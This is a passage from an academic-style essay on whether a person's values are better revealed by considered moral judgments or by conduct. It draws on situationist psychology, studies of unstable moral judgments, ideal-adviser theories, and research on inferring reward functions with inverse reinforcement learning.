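Doris replies that averages don't help much in predicting a particular act, and notes that Epstein himself called this "usually hopeless". The last column supports him, since the correlation with the next act can't rise above .45, the square root of .2, however many acts an observer averages. This is a serious problem for predicting whether a friend will keep a secret tomorrow, but it matters less for judging how much the friend values loyalty, because an average over many occasions can be informative about that even if any single act is hard to predict.

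The formula assumes that the acts come from a fair mix of situations. A bank clerk whose cash balances every evening for a month has acted honestly many times, but always with auditors checking, so her record is weak evidence of how she fills in her tax return. Doris thinks much of the regularity people see in their friends also comes from the situations, because most people spend their lives in a narrow range of them and their friends see them in an even narrower one.

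William Fleeson proposed in 2001 that a trait is a distribution of states, meaning the range of ways a person acts and how often she acts in each. Students in his studies reported several times a day, for two or three weeks, how talkative, organized or friendly they had just been. A typical student varied at least as much from hour to hour as students differed from one another. But students' averages were very stable, with correlations of around .9 between one half of the reports and the other.

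On Fleeson's view, an honest person may sometimes lie, as long as most of her conduct is honest or nearly so. A study he published with Peter Meindl and others in 2015 also found stable differences between people in moral behavior. But the participants reported their own conduct, so some of that stability may have come from their fixed opinions of themselves.

### Inconsistent to whom?

An average can also hide what is most distinctive about a person. Walter Mischel's 1968 book did much to start the situationist movement in psychology, but he complained that readers had wrongly taken him to mean that people show no consistency. He and Yuichi Shoda looked for consistency in how each person's behavior changes between situations. With Jack Wright, they had observers follow 84 children at a summer camp for children with behavior problems, for an average of 167 hours each. Two children might lash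 out equally often overall, one when other children teased him and the other when an adult warned him. For some kinds of behavior, these if-then patterns were fairly stable over the summer.

To find such patterns, an observer has to group situations by what they mean to the person. A bowling alley and an office look different, but a man who feels criticized in both may become defensive in both. The psychologist John Johnson, quoted in the Stanford encyclopedia, complains that Mischel and Shoda's theory only gives new names to ordinary beliefs and desires. Even if he is right, an if-then pattern is useful to someone trying to work out what a person wants.

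Sreenivasan (2002), in *Errors about errors*, raises a similar objection to the situationists' use of evidence about schoolchildren. A child who pockets loose change may think finders are keepers, and one who lies to protect a classmate may think kindness matters more than the truth. If the researchers count both acts as dishonest, some of the inconsistency they find is a disagreement with the children about what honesty requires. Rachana Kamtekar argued in 2004 that conduct can look erratic to an observer and still make sense given the person's own goals and view of her situation.

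This reply works well for the loose change but less well for the answer key, because a child who secretly changes his answers probably knows he is cheating. And if defenders of character can choose an interpretation after seeing the results, they can make anyone look consistent, much as we could with Sen's dinner guest and the last apple. They need evidence of how the person saw the situation at the time. Some of Milgram's participants provided it by their distress. An observer described how one confident businessman became "a twitching and stuttering wreck" within 20 minutes. He evidently thought something was wrong, but he still obeyed to the end.

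### Neither virtue nor vice

Miller agrees with Harman and Doris that most people aren't compassionate, but he thinks they do have broad traits. In his view, many people have lasting dispositions to help that are inactive until guilt, embarrassment, empathy or a moderately good mood triggers them. A compassionate person, by contrast, would pick up the dropped papers in any mood. Miller calls these trigger-dependent dispositions mixed traits because they are too unreliable to be virtues but not bad enough to be vices.

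He supports this with an experiment by Miho Toi and Batson in which students heard an interview with Carol, a fictional classmate who had broken both legs and fallen behind in the course. Of the students told to listen objectively, 33% offered to go over the lecture notes with her, compared with 71% of those told to imagine how she felt.

Miller's theory explains how a small change can have a large effect on people who have lasting concerns. But Toi and Batson compared two groups, so their results don't show that the same student would respond to empathy again the following week. And if nearly everyone has those concerns, we can't learn much from them about how one person's values differ from another's.

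What prompts someone to help also affects what the help is evidence of. A person who helps because she imagines Carol's worry seems to care about Carol, at least at that moment, but if she helps to stop feeling embarrassed, she would be just as happy to end the embarrassment another way.

### What an observer can infer

A single act is better evidence about a person if most people in the same situation would have acted differently. Being friendly at a party where everyone is friendly, for example, is weak evidence that someone is a friendly person. In *Character and Consistency*, a chapter of his 2002 book, Doris calls a situation diagnostic if it is so unfavorable to a behavior that people who still behave that way probably do so because of something about themselves.

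Suppose, for illustration, that half of the participants in Milgram's experiment cared a great deal about strangers' pain, and that 50% of them obeyed to the end, compared with 80% of the rest. Overall, 65% would have obeyed, as in the real experiment. Learning that a man obeyed would lower the chance that he cared a great deal from 50% to 38%, while learning that he refused would raise it to 71%. Whenever most people give in, refusing is more informative than giving in, so we should be slower to condemn those who obeyed than to admire those who refused.

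A varied record of conduct is better evidence than any single act, but adding up the acts doesn't show why people did them. Comparing conduct between situations can narrow down the possible motives. When Milgram let participants choose the shock level themselves, only one in 40 went to the maximum. When two scientists gave contradictory orders, participants stopped almost at once. When the scientist gave his orders by telephone, far fewer people obeyed to the end, and some pretended to give stronger shocks than they did.

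Each version used different people, so the pattern describes the group, not any one participant. But it makes cruelty an unlikely explanation. The secret weak shocks also suggest that many participants were afraid of a confrontation and hadn't simply decided that the scientist knew best. John Sabini and Maury Silver argued in 2005 that confusion and fear of embarrassment explain many situationist results, and that people underestimate how strongly this fear affects them. If so, the participants' conduct is evidence of a real motive, but one that few of them would list among their values.

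### When the situation changes the judgment

Pressure can also change what a person thinks is right, or stop her from considering the question. Some of the hurried seminarians told Darley and Batson that they hadn't seen the man in the doorway as someone they needed to make a moral decision about. In the experiment with the crash next door, the stranger's calm may have made people think that nothing serious had happened. One of Milgram's obedient participants later described his thinking as "So he's dead. I did my job!" Doris points out that such remarks may be excuses made up afterwards, but he sees no reason to think they all are.

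If the situation also changed these people's judgments, asking them on the spot would have revealed no gap between judgment and conduct. A seminarian who didn't notice that the man needed help wasn't acting against his better judgment when he walked past. The night before, he would probably have said that anyone should stop for a sick man. That answer is closer to a considered moral judgment, because he would have been calm and would have had the important fact in mind.

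A seminarian's failure to notice the coughing is still some evidence of what he values, because people tend to notice what they care about. One who had once collapsed in the street himself might have heard it however late he was. But even someone who cares a great deal can miss things when he is rushing, so a single lapse of attention is weak evidence, just as a single act is.

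## How far can considered moral judgments be trusted?

A seminarian's calm opinion the night before is a useful check on his conduct only if that opinion is fairly steady. Small features of a situation can change what people do, and psychologists have found that equally small details can change what people judge to be right.

### Arguing for the opposite view

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to fill in a moral survey on a clipboard. Each person rated 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the others rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email to fight terrorism.

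The researchers then asked each person to turn back to the first page, read three of the answers aloud and explain them. As the page turned, a slip of paper carrying two of those statements stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing versions with the opposite meaning. Someone who had strongly agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email now found her mark beside a statement that it should be permitted.

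Participants noticed just under half of the reversals, even counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. 69% of participants accepted at least one reversed answer. Three raters who didn't know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations. Based on their unanimous ratings, 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

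These people had opinions. The researchers left out neutral answers, and the reversals that people missed moved their answers an average of 4.4 points along the scale. Even when the original answer was a 1 or a 9, people missed 31% of the reversals. Those who said they had strong moral views were no better at noticing. But politically active people noticed more reversals in statements about current issues than in statements about general principles, so familiarity with a question may help.

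Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that these people had no real moral attitudes, because that would imply that about half the population has no view on the most prominent moral issues of the day. A person who sees her own mark on a page may reasonably assume that she had a reason for it, and on a question like surveillance there are decent reasons on both sides. A survey filled in during a walk also falls well short of a considered moral judgment. But the experiment does show that a fluent and apparently sincere defense of a position is weak evidence that the speaker held it a few minutes earlier.

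### Philosophers and the order of questions

In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested whether people trained in philosophy have steadier moral judgments. They compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each person judged two trolley problems in which a runaway boxcar is heading toward five people. In Switch, someone diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. The other problem was either Push, in which someone shoves a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person into its path.

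The order of the cases mattered most for Switch. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), people rated it 3.2 on average when they saw it first and 4.2 when they saw it second. The average rating for Push hardly changed, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. As a result, people were more likely to rate the two cases alike if Switch came second.

| Gave both cases the same rating | Switch first | Switch second |
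|---|---|---|
| Push and Switch, all participants | 24% | 45% |
| Drop and Switch, all participants | 46% | 70% |
| Either pair, ethics specialists | 26% | 56% |
| Either pair, other philosophers | 42% | 52% |

The difference between 24% and 45% implies that order changed the answer for at least a fifth of the people who saw Push and Switch. Philosophers were about as susceptible as everyone else. The larger shift among professors who specialize in ethics could be due to chance.

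Wording had an even larger effect. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. Program A saves 200 for certain, while Program B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Some participants instead read that 600 would die under Program A, which is the same outcome. Across this scenario and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when they read how many people would be saved, and 79% when they read how many would die. The figures for other participants were 43% and 83%.

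The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make it sensible to prefer the certain option. But if people read it that way, the wording should have affected their answers to the second scenario as much as their answers to the first. The effect was weaker in the second scenario because people shifted their second answer toward their first.

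Reflection didn't reduce the effects of order and wording. The researchers told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others but were affected just as much. Philosophers who said they were experts on these problems, or had held a stable opinion about them beforehand, were no less affected. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later work has confirmed that order affects philosophers' judgments.

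Rawls required a considered judgment to be stable, so he could say that a verdict that depends on the order of the questions was never a considered judgment. But this makes considered judgments harder to recognize, because question order also affected philosophers who thought their opinions were stable. A researcher would have to ask the same person the same questions in different orders and wordings, and keep only the answers that don't change. The small shift in judgments about the Push case suggests that some answers would probably stay the same.

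Conduct can be just as unsteady as judgments, as Bostyn's participants showed when they faced the same choice twice. Unsteadiness in people's judgments is therefore not a reason to prefer their conduct as evidence of what they value.

### Reasons that come after the verdict

A person's reasons might show which of her moral judgments to trust, unless she makes them up afterwards. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that people usually make up their reasons after judging. In his view, they reach a verdict from a quick feeling and then use reasoning to defend it. If he is right, thinking longer about a moral question mostly gives people better arguments for what they already felt.

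Haidt's best-known evidence comes from a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have protected sex while on vacation. Haidt and his colleagues wrote the story so that nobody is harmed. At first, 20% of participants said that what the two had done was OK. After an interviewer challenged the others' reasons, that figure rose only to 32%. Many of the rest still condemned the act after running out of reasons, which Haidt calls moral dumbfounding.

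Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, dispute this reading. People may not believe the act was harmless, whatever the story stipulates. They may also think it was wrong to take the risk even though no harm resulted, as most people think about a drunk driver who gets home safely. Royzman and colleagues found 14 participants who had neither reason to object, and only three of them disapproved of the act.

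Other participants may have said "not OK" to report what society thinks, which would be Hare's inverted-commas use again. Uhlmann and Zhu found that people were less often dumbfounded when justifying their opinion of the person than when justifying their opinion of the act. Some people who seem to have no reason may therefore be reacting to what the act suggests about the person's character, and have trouble only because the interviewer asks about the act.

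Even genuine dumbfounding, where people can't give reasons for a moral judgment, wouldn't discredit the judgment. Native speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule, and they are usually right. Rawls wanted considered judgments that didn't come from consciously applying a theory, so he would expect some people to be unable to explain theirs.

The clipboard experiment supports Haidt on one point, since people readily produced reasons for views they hadn't expressed. But it also raises a difficulty for him, because if people had strong gut feelings about surveillance or prostitution, a reversed statement should have felt wrong to them, and half the time it apparently didn't.

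### Making judgments fit together

In reflective equilibrium, Rawls's method for correcting unreliable moral judgments, a person starts from her considered judgments and looks for principles that would explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, she revises whichever she is less sure of, and continues until her principles and judgments fit together.

Suppose she approves of diverting the boxcar and condemns pushing the hiker. She first tries the principle of always saving the greater number, but it conflicts with her judgment about Push. She then tries the doctrine of double effect, according to which killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. This fits both judgments, but it also implies that Drop is wrong. If Drop seems acceptable to her, she has to give up either that judgment or the doctrine. In the wider version of the method,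 she must also test her principles against rival moral theories and what she knows about people and society, including how she formed her own opinions.

Reflective equilibrium lets a person discard a moral judgment once she learns that it depended on the order in which the questions were asked. But Richard Brandt and others objected that the method starts from what people already believe, so it may only make their prejudices consistent. The slaveholders in Huckleberry Finn's town could have had consistent views about property. A defender can reply that the wide version of the method would require them to examine their beliefs about the people they enslaved, and those beliefs were false.

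Rawls left open whether everyone would reach the same principles, and this is harder to show. People who see Push before Switch are more likely to judge the two cases alike, and might then choose different principles from those who see Switch first. In a 2012 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found some evidence of this: 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after seeing the cases in one order, compared with 46% after the other. Their 2015 study found no such effect (59% against 62%), so it is uncertain whether the order of cases influences principles as well as verdicts.

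### What a better-informed self would want

Another approach corrects desires by adding information. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. By this test, a smoker's desire for cigarettes is irrational if it would disappear after she had done this with everything known about smoking. Otherwise it is rational, even if her doctor disapproves.

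Peter Railton developed a related idea in 1986. In his example, a traveler named Lonnie feels ill and wants milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk would make him feel worse, while clear fluids would help. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with full knowledge of himself and his situation and no errors in his reasoning. For Railton, what is good for Lonnie is what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want, in this case clear fluids.

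Philosophers call such a figure an ideal adviser. He has to give advice rather than set an example because his situation differs from that of the person he advises. A fully informed traveler doesn't need a guidebook, for example, but would advise an ordinary traveler to use one. Michael Smith makes the point with Watson's squash player, who has just lost and wants to hit his opponent. A perfectly rational player would walk over and shake hands. But if the real player would lose control when he got close, his adviser would tell him to leave the court.

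The theory seems to fit the smoker's case, since she says she would be better off without cigarettes and might expect her adviser to agree. Three objections make it less clear what the adviser would say, or why the smoker should listen.

J. David Velleman argued in 1988 that there is no single way to bring the facts vividly to mind. One smoker may study a table of death rates and another a picture of a blackened lung, and the same information may leave them with different desires. In the disease scenario, for example, philosophers who read equivalent descriptions of the same two programs made very different choices. Someone has to choose which description the adviser should use, because the facts alone don't determine it.

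David Sobel objected in 1994 that an adviser would need to know what two lives are like from the inside to compare them fairly, but that some experiences rule out others. Nobody can know what it is like to be an Amish person who has never encountered the rest of modern society while also remembering what that society offers. The adviser could live the lives one after another, forgetting each before starting the next, but would then have to recall them all to compare them. Someone who remembers so many lives may not be able to judge any of them as the person living it would. Sobel also suspects that such an adviser might see our limited lives as we would see life after a severe brain injury, and wish us dead.

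In 1995, Connie Rosati questioned the authority of the ideal adviser, a fully informed version of the person being advised. Learning what many lives are like would change a person's character, perhaps so much that she no longer cared about the same things. A timid woman who learned how it feels to take great risks might stop being timid. If her adviser is bold, she can ask why the adviser's wishes should count as hers. An adviser who has to stay timid may be unable to appreciate what a bold life offers. Choosing which of her traits the adviser should keep means deciding which traits are worth having, so the theory relies on the kind of value judgment it was supposed to produce.

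A defender can accept part of this and trust only the advice that all reasonable versions of the adviser would give. They would all tell Lonnie not to drink the milk, because he already wants to feel better and is wrong only about how to do it. They might well disagree about whether the smoker should give up a pleasure for a few more years of life. Full information works best at correcting mistakes about means, but much of the gap between judgment and conduct is about ends.

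### Removing errors from preferences

Economists have a similar project. They traditionally assumed that people have stable preferences that don't depend on context, and that satisfying those preferences makes people better off. When experiments showed that choices do depend on context, many economists treated the deviations as mistakes and tried to work out what people would have chosen without them. Bernheim and Rangel proposed one way to do this, and Carrera and colleagues did something similar with gym visits.

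Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this preference purification in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They object that it assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and they see no psychological evidence for such an agent.

A man in a cafeteria takes cake if the cake is at the front of the counter, and fruit if the fruit is. He has no false beliefs about cake and makes no error in logic. He just finds food more attractive when it is in front of him. If he became a perfect reasoner overnight, he might still want whichever he saw first, so correcting his reasoning wouldn't reveal the true preference an economist might say he has. By contrast, an American who steps in front of a car in Britain has a false belief about which direction traffic comes from, and correcting it shows plainly what he wanted.

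*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by changing the standard of rationality from how a person reasons to whether her attitudes fit together, which is called structural rationality. An economist can then ask what someone would prefer if her attitudes were coherent, without assuming that a hidden agent already has those preferences.

This avoids the inner agent, but people can usually become coherent in more than one way. The smoker could quit or stop minding that she smokes. Similarly, when Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants saw the rules they had broken, many changed their choices, but others dropped the rule. Coherence alone doesn't determine which they should have done.

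### Whose values does an observer find?

If neither information nor coherence settles which side of a conflict represents a person, experiments suggest that observers often rely on their own moral views. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) studied how people identify someone's "true self", the person he is deep down. One group read about a man who felt a strong distaste for people who had gay sex but concluded, on reflection, that homosexuality was perfectly acceptable. Another group read about a man who strongly desired other men but concluded, on reflection, that homosexuality was wrong.

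Liberal participants tended to treat the accepting man's belief as part of his true self but not the condemning man's, and conservatives did the reverse. Neither group followed a general rule that reflection reveals the true self, which would include both men's beliefs, or that feeling does, which would include neither.

People apply the word "values" in much the same way. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, gave 54 students one of two stories about Jim. In one, Jim believes in racial equality but sometimes feels and acts on a pull toward discrimination. In the other, loosely based on Huckleberry Finn, he believes in discrimination but sometimes feels and acts on a pull toward equality. In both, he wishes the pull would go away. Students leaned toward saying that the second Jim values equality despite his beliefs,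 and toward denying that the first Jim values discrimination.

Another 139 people read about a man who resolved to do one thing and then did the opposite. They rated their agreement that he showed weakness of will at an average of 5.7 out of 9 when he had resolved to stop killing or robbing people for money and then did it again. The average was 2.7 when he had resolved to continue and his conscience stopped him.

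The general pattern has held up in a larger study. In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) tested 803 Americans in repeats of two of Newman, Bloom and Knobe's original experiments, though not the one about belief and feeling. Participants read about people who had changed and rated from 1 to 9 how far each change expressed the person's true self.

| Average rating | Changes that liberals favor | Changes that conservatives favor |
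|---|---|---|
| Liberal participants | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| Conservative participants | 5.6 | 6.6 |

Participants were also somewhat more likely to attribute moral improvements than moral declines to the true self. On average, they attributed 2.7 out of four improvements to it, compared with 2.1 out of four declines. *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self* reports that the belief in a good true self holds across several cultures and even among people with a low opinion of humanity.

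When a liberal and a conservative read about the same man and reach opposite conclusions about who he really is, at least one of them is mistaken, though both assumed that his true self is whatever they consider good. That assumption can therefore mislead observers even if, as an optimist could say, people really are good deep down.

These results strengthen the suspicion that readers side with Huck's conduct because they approve of protecting Jim. Readers may also side with the smoker's judgment because they approve of quitting. A doctor who imagines the smoker's ideal adviser will probably imagine someone who tells her to quit, and an economist who thinks people should save more may call spending the error.

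One check is to keep the psychology the same and reverse the moral content. Imagine a woman who thinks on reflection that she ought to give money to refugees, but never does. Another woman thinks on reflection that she ought to report refugees who are hiding from the police, but never does. An observer who likes refugees may say that both women really value them, relying on the first woman's judgment and the second woman's conduct. To justify treating the two cases differently, he needs a difference between the women other than which outcome he prefers. He could find out whether each woman privately regrets her inaction, whether she would commit herself now to acting next month, and whether her judgment stays the same when someone words the question differently.

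## Can a learning algorithm work out values from behavior alone?

An observer's moral views can distort how he reads other people's values, so one might hope to use a computer program that has none. Researchers have written such programs, mostly for practical reasons. Nobody knows how to write down everything people want from a robot that clears a table, but it is easy to show the robot how people do it. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program takes a record of what someone does and searches for a reward function that would explain it, meaning a function that assigns a number to how good each action or outcome is for that person.

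Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed that the person behaves optimally, and noted that many reward functions usually fit the same behavior. A function that gives every outcome zero reward always fits, because it makes all behavior equally good. Ng and Russell therefore suggested choosing a reward function that makes the observed behavior clearly better than the alternatives.

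Copying what people do would be simpler for a program than inferring their goals, but a program that copied a smoker would only learn to smoke. A program with an accurate model of her goals might help her achieve them better than she can by herself.

### Noisy but rational

People rarely behave optimally, so most researchers now assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones, with some random error. In the usual formula, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its value:

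P(a) ∝ e^(α·v(a))

Here v(a) is the value of option a to the person, and α measures how reliably she picks the best option. If α is 0, she chooses at random, and as α grows, she gets closer to always picking the best option. This model is called noisy-rational choice.

Suppose α is 1 and the smoker smokes on 80% of the occasions when she could. She is four times as likely to smoke as to abstain, so the difference in value must be ln 4, or about 1.39 units. The program would reach the same figure if she told everyone that she wanted to quit, because the formula doesn't include what she says. Kaiser's formula for attitudes uses the same log-odds, but it separates the person's attitude from the difficulty of the act. The noisy-rational formula attributes the log-odds entirely to the values of the options, so nicotine dependence would count as part of how much she values smoking.

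Economists who study choices over time independently arrived at much the same formula, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They describe what they believe is the largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning, in which Google Maps learned drivers' preferences about traffic, distance, hills and scenery from 110 million trips. Its recommendations improved by 16% to 24% on a measure of route quality.

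The assumption that people's behavior reflects what they want is reasonable for drivers, who mostly take the routes they want. It works badly when someone keeps making the same mistake, because the algorithm will treat the mistake as a preference.

### Planners and reward functions

A program could avoid this error if it also learned how people go wrong. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that a program can't learn this from behavior alone. They explain a person's behavior using a reward function and a planner, which is the process (rational or not) that turns the reward function into behavior. Weakness of will, false beliefs and bad habits are all part of the planner.

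The basic theorem is that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces the observed behavior whatever the reward function is. A smoker's behavior is therefore consistent with her loving smoking, hating it, or caring only about something unrelated to it.

Three pairs of planner and reward function are especially simple. The table applies them to the smoker.

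| The smoker is | Her planner | Her reward function | What would serve her values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Picks the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Letting her smoke |
| Indifferent | Produces her behavior whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | Nothing, since she values nothing |
| Perfectly perverse | Picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Stopping her from smoking, and from doing everything else she does |

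The perverse reading is a little like what she says about cigarettes, but it also implies that she would rather not eat breakfast, call her mother or buy nicotine patches, since she does all of these.

Watching her for longer wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the program already knows what she would do in every possible situation. This makes the problem worse than the one Ng and Russell described, because more varied evidence can remove most of the ambiguity if a program knows how someone plans. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that if people choose in roughly the noisy-rational way, a program can recover their reward function, up to a constant, by observing them in sufficiently different environments.

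An AI system that acted on the wrong reward function could do a lot of harm. Suppose it must either hand the smoker a cigarette or withhold it, and rewards run from −1 to 1. Regret is the difference between the reward from the best choice and the reward from the system's choice, both measured by her reward function. The largest possible regret is 2, which occurs if the system hands over the cigarette when that is worth −1 to her and withholding it is worth 1. If the system knows nothing about her reward function, either choice risks a regret of 2. The best it can do is toss a coin, which guarantees an average regret of at most 1. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result by Tom Everitt and colleagues. Whatever an AI system does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible.

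### Why simplicity doesn't help

That bound assumes that every reward function is possible. When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a policy called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem of inferring values from behavior.

They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces the smoker's behavior is a million characters long. No pair of planner and reward function can be much shorter, because running the planner on the reward function reproduces her behavior. The indifferent reading needs those million characters plus a brief instruction to ignore rewards. The rational and perverse readings also add only a few lines, so all three are about as simple as an explanation of her behavior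 can be.

The sensible reading that she values her health but gives in to temptation probably takes longer to write down, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects her. In anchoring, for example, an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, changes how much he will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner would have to include details like these and count them as errors, not tastes.

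Armstrong and Mindermann present this last step as a conjecture, and it is open to doubt. Perhaps the shortest program that reproduces her behavior works by calculating what she values and then applying her biases, because her brain does something similar. The sensible reading would then be as simple as any other. But the reversed reading, on which she wants to be ill and plans everything backwards, would be almost as simple. Reversing both the planner and the reward function takes only a few more characters, and a difference that small can depend on the programming language.

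A programmer who forbade the three simple pairs would still be left with many that are nearly as simple, such as one that treats the smoker as rational on weekdays and indifferent at weekends.

### What the theorem leaves open

It may still be possible to know what the smoker values. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, rejects the reading of the theorem that rules this out, as well as the view that the theorem has no practical importance. People judge each other's preferences and lapses every day and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, such as that people are at least weakly rational and that anchoring is a bias. A program can use such assumptions too, if someone supplies them.

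They compare their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is loose, because what the smoker values is a fact about her, whether or not it is worth valuing. The algorithm needs the assumptions to separate her values from her mistakes.

Asking her doesn't remove the need for assumptions, because statements are behavior too. A complete record of her behavior would include her saying "I want to quit" when a friend asks. On the rational reading, this shows only that she finds it rewarding to say so, perhaps because her friend is then kinder to her. Armstrong points out that a program could treat everything people have ever written in this way, as we treat a dishonest politician's speech. To count her words as testimony about her values, the program needs the assumption that people who say such things are usually trying to tell the truth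 and usually know what they want.

The evidence that helped distinguish weakness of will from a hidden preference also depends on assumptions. When a smoker deposits money that she will lose if she smokes, we take it as a sign that she wants to quit, but a program could infer that she enjoys signing contracts. What we know about people makes that explanation implausible, but her behavior alone doesn't refute it. So conduct needs interpretation too. Someone who trusts conduct over statements has to defend an assumption about how people plan, just as someone who trusts statements has to defend the assumption that people are sincere.

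Looking inside a person's head might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She bets either because she wants his money and thinks her cards are better, or because she wants to flatter him by losing and thinks from his confidence that his cards are better. The bet is the same either way, but the calculation behind it differs. But to tell which calculation she is making, an observer needs to know what each part of it stands for, and the parts of a brain aren't labeled.

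Armstrong describes two possibilities for how many assumptions a program would need. In the optimistic one, programmers label a few examples of preferences and biases, and the program can then learn the rest from psychology papers and novels. In the pessimistic one, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate. He thinks anchoring is formally very close to a taste. Preferences and biases are hard to separate in cases like Sugden's cafeteria example, in which a man wants whichever dessert is at the front of the counter. People disagree about whether he has a bias or just likes what he sees, so they would label him differently.

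### Building in the biases

One way to supply assumptions is to tell the algorithm which kinds of mistake to consider. The program in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) allows for people who hold false beliefs or abandon their plans when temptation is near. It assigns probabilities to combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases according to how well each combination explains a person's behavior.

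"Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents" tests a program that infers people's preferences from the routes they take on simple maps with a vegetarian café and two branches of a donut store. Alice takes the shortest route to the café, passes a donut store and goes in. If she had set out for donuts, she would have gone to the other branch, which was nearer. The program infers that either her choices are very noisy or she preferred the café and gave in to temptation. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the donut store, which suggests she foresaw that she would be tempted.

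In a further test, one person went to the donut store twice and to the café once, by Beth's longer route. The program estimated a 0.59 probability that this person preferred the café. A version that didn't allow for temptation favored the donut store, because it had to treat the detour as random error. When 50 people saw the same three trips, 54% said the person preferred the café. That is close to an even split, though Evans and colleagues count it as agreement with their program. Still, the result shows that many people don't assume someone prefers what she chooses most often.

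The program could reach this answer only because its designers decided what to count as a preference. They treated a meal's value before any discount for delay as what the person really wants, and the discount as a bias. Carrera and colleagues made a similar decision about gym visits. A critic who thinks the person at the donut counter knows best what she wants could build a different program and get the opposite answer from the same three trips.

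Biases can even make behavior more informative about values. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated drivers who wanted to change lanes and cared about speed to different degrees. Drivers who planned well ahead all merged in much the same way, so a program that observed them learned almost nothing about which of four reward functions they had. Shortsighted drivers also merged if they cared little about speed, but swerved off the road to overtake if they cared a lot. A program that correctly modeled them as shortsighted gained about half the information needed to identify their reward function. Similarly, if people with perfect self-control always refuse a cigarette, their refusals won't show how much they like smoking, but the lapses of people with less self-control might.

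This works only if the program's model of the bias is roughly right. When Chan and colleagues' program modeled biased people as noisily rational, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behavior. In many cases, modeling the right type of bias was enough for a large improvement, even if the model had the bias's strength wrong.

All of these people were simulated. Chan and colleagues explain that to check a program's conclusions about real people, they would have needed to know what those people valued. They could have asked, but then they would have had to decide how far to trust the answers. Researchers who test such programs therefore face the same problem the programs are meant to solve.

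Decisions made under uncertainty can also reveal what a person values. If a doctor treats patients who have only a 20% chance of being ill, and she weighs the risks correctly, she must think that leaving an ill person untreated is at least four times as bad as treating a healthy one. Treating patients who are certainly ill and sending home those who are certainly well wouldn't show which mistake she thinks is worse. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves that preferences are easier to identify when decisions of this kind involve more uncertainty, and that under certain conditions a program can identify them exactly even if the person doesn't decide optimally.

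People also get better at pursuing their goals. Someone trying to quit smoking may fail for months before she finds a method that works, and her early failures are poor evidence of what she wanted. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how a program could learn from a person who is still improving. They prove guarantees for some methods and show that no guarantee is possible for others.

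### When the model is slightly wrong

No model of human planning will be exactly right. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that, in the worst case, a small error in the model can lead to a large error in the inferred values.

Suppose a cigarette brings a smoker pleasure tonight and harm tomorrow, and she multiplies tomorrow's harm by δ when she decides. Her 80% rate of smoking then shows only that the pleasure minus δ times the harm is 1.39. If a program assumes that δ is 0.9, her behavior fits both a pleasure of 1.39 with no harm and a pleasure of 91.39 with a harm of 100. If δ really is 0.9, either answer will do, because both favor smoking by 1.39. But if δ is really 0.95, the second answer makes smoking worth 91.39 − 95 = −3.61 to her, which wrongly implies that she prefers not to smoke. If the pleasure and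 harm were larger, a smaller error in δ would be enough to reverse her preference.

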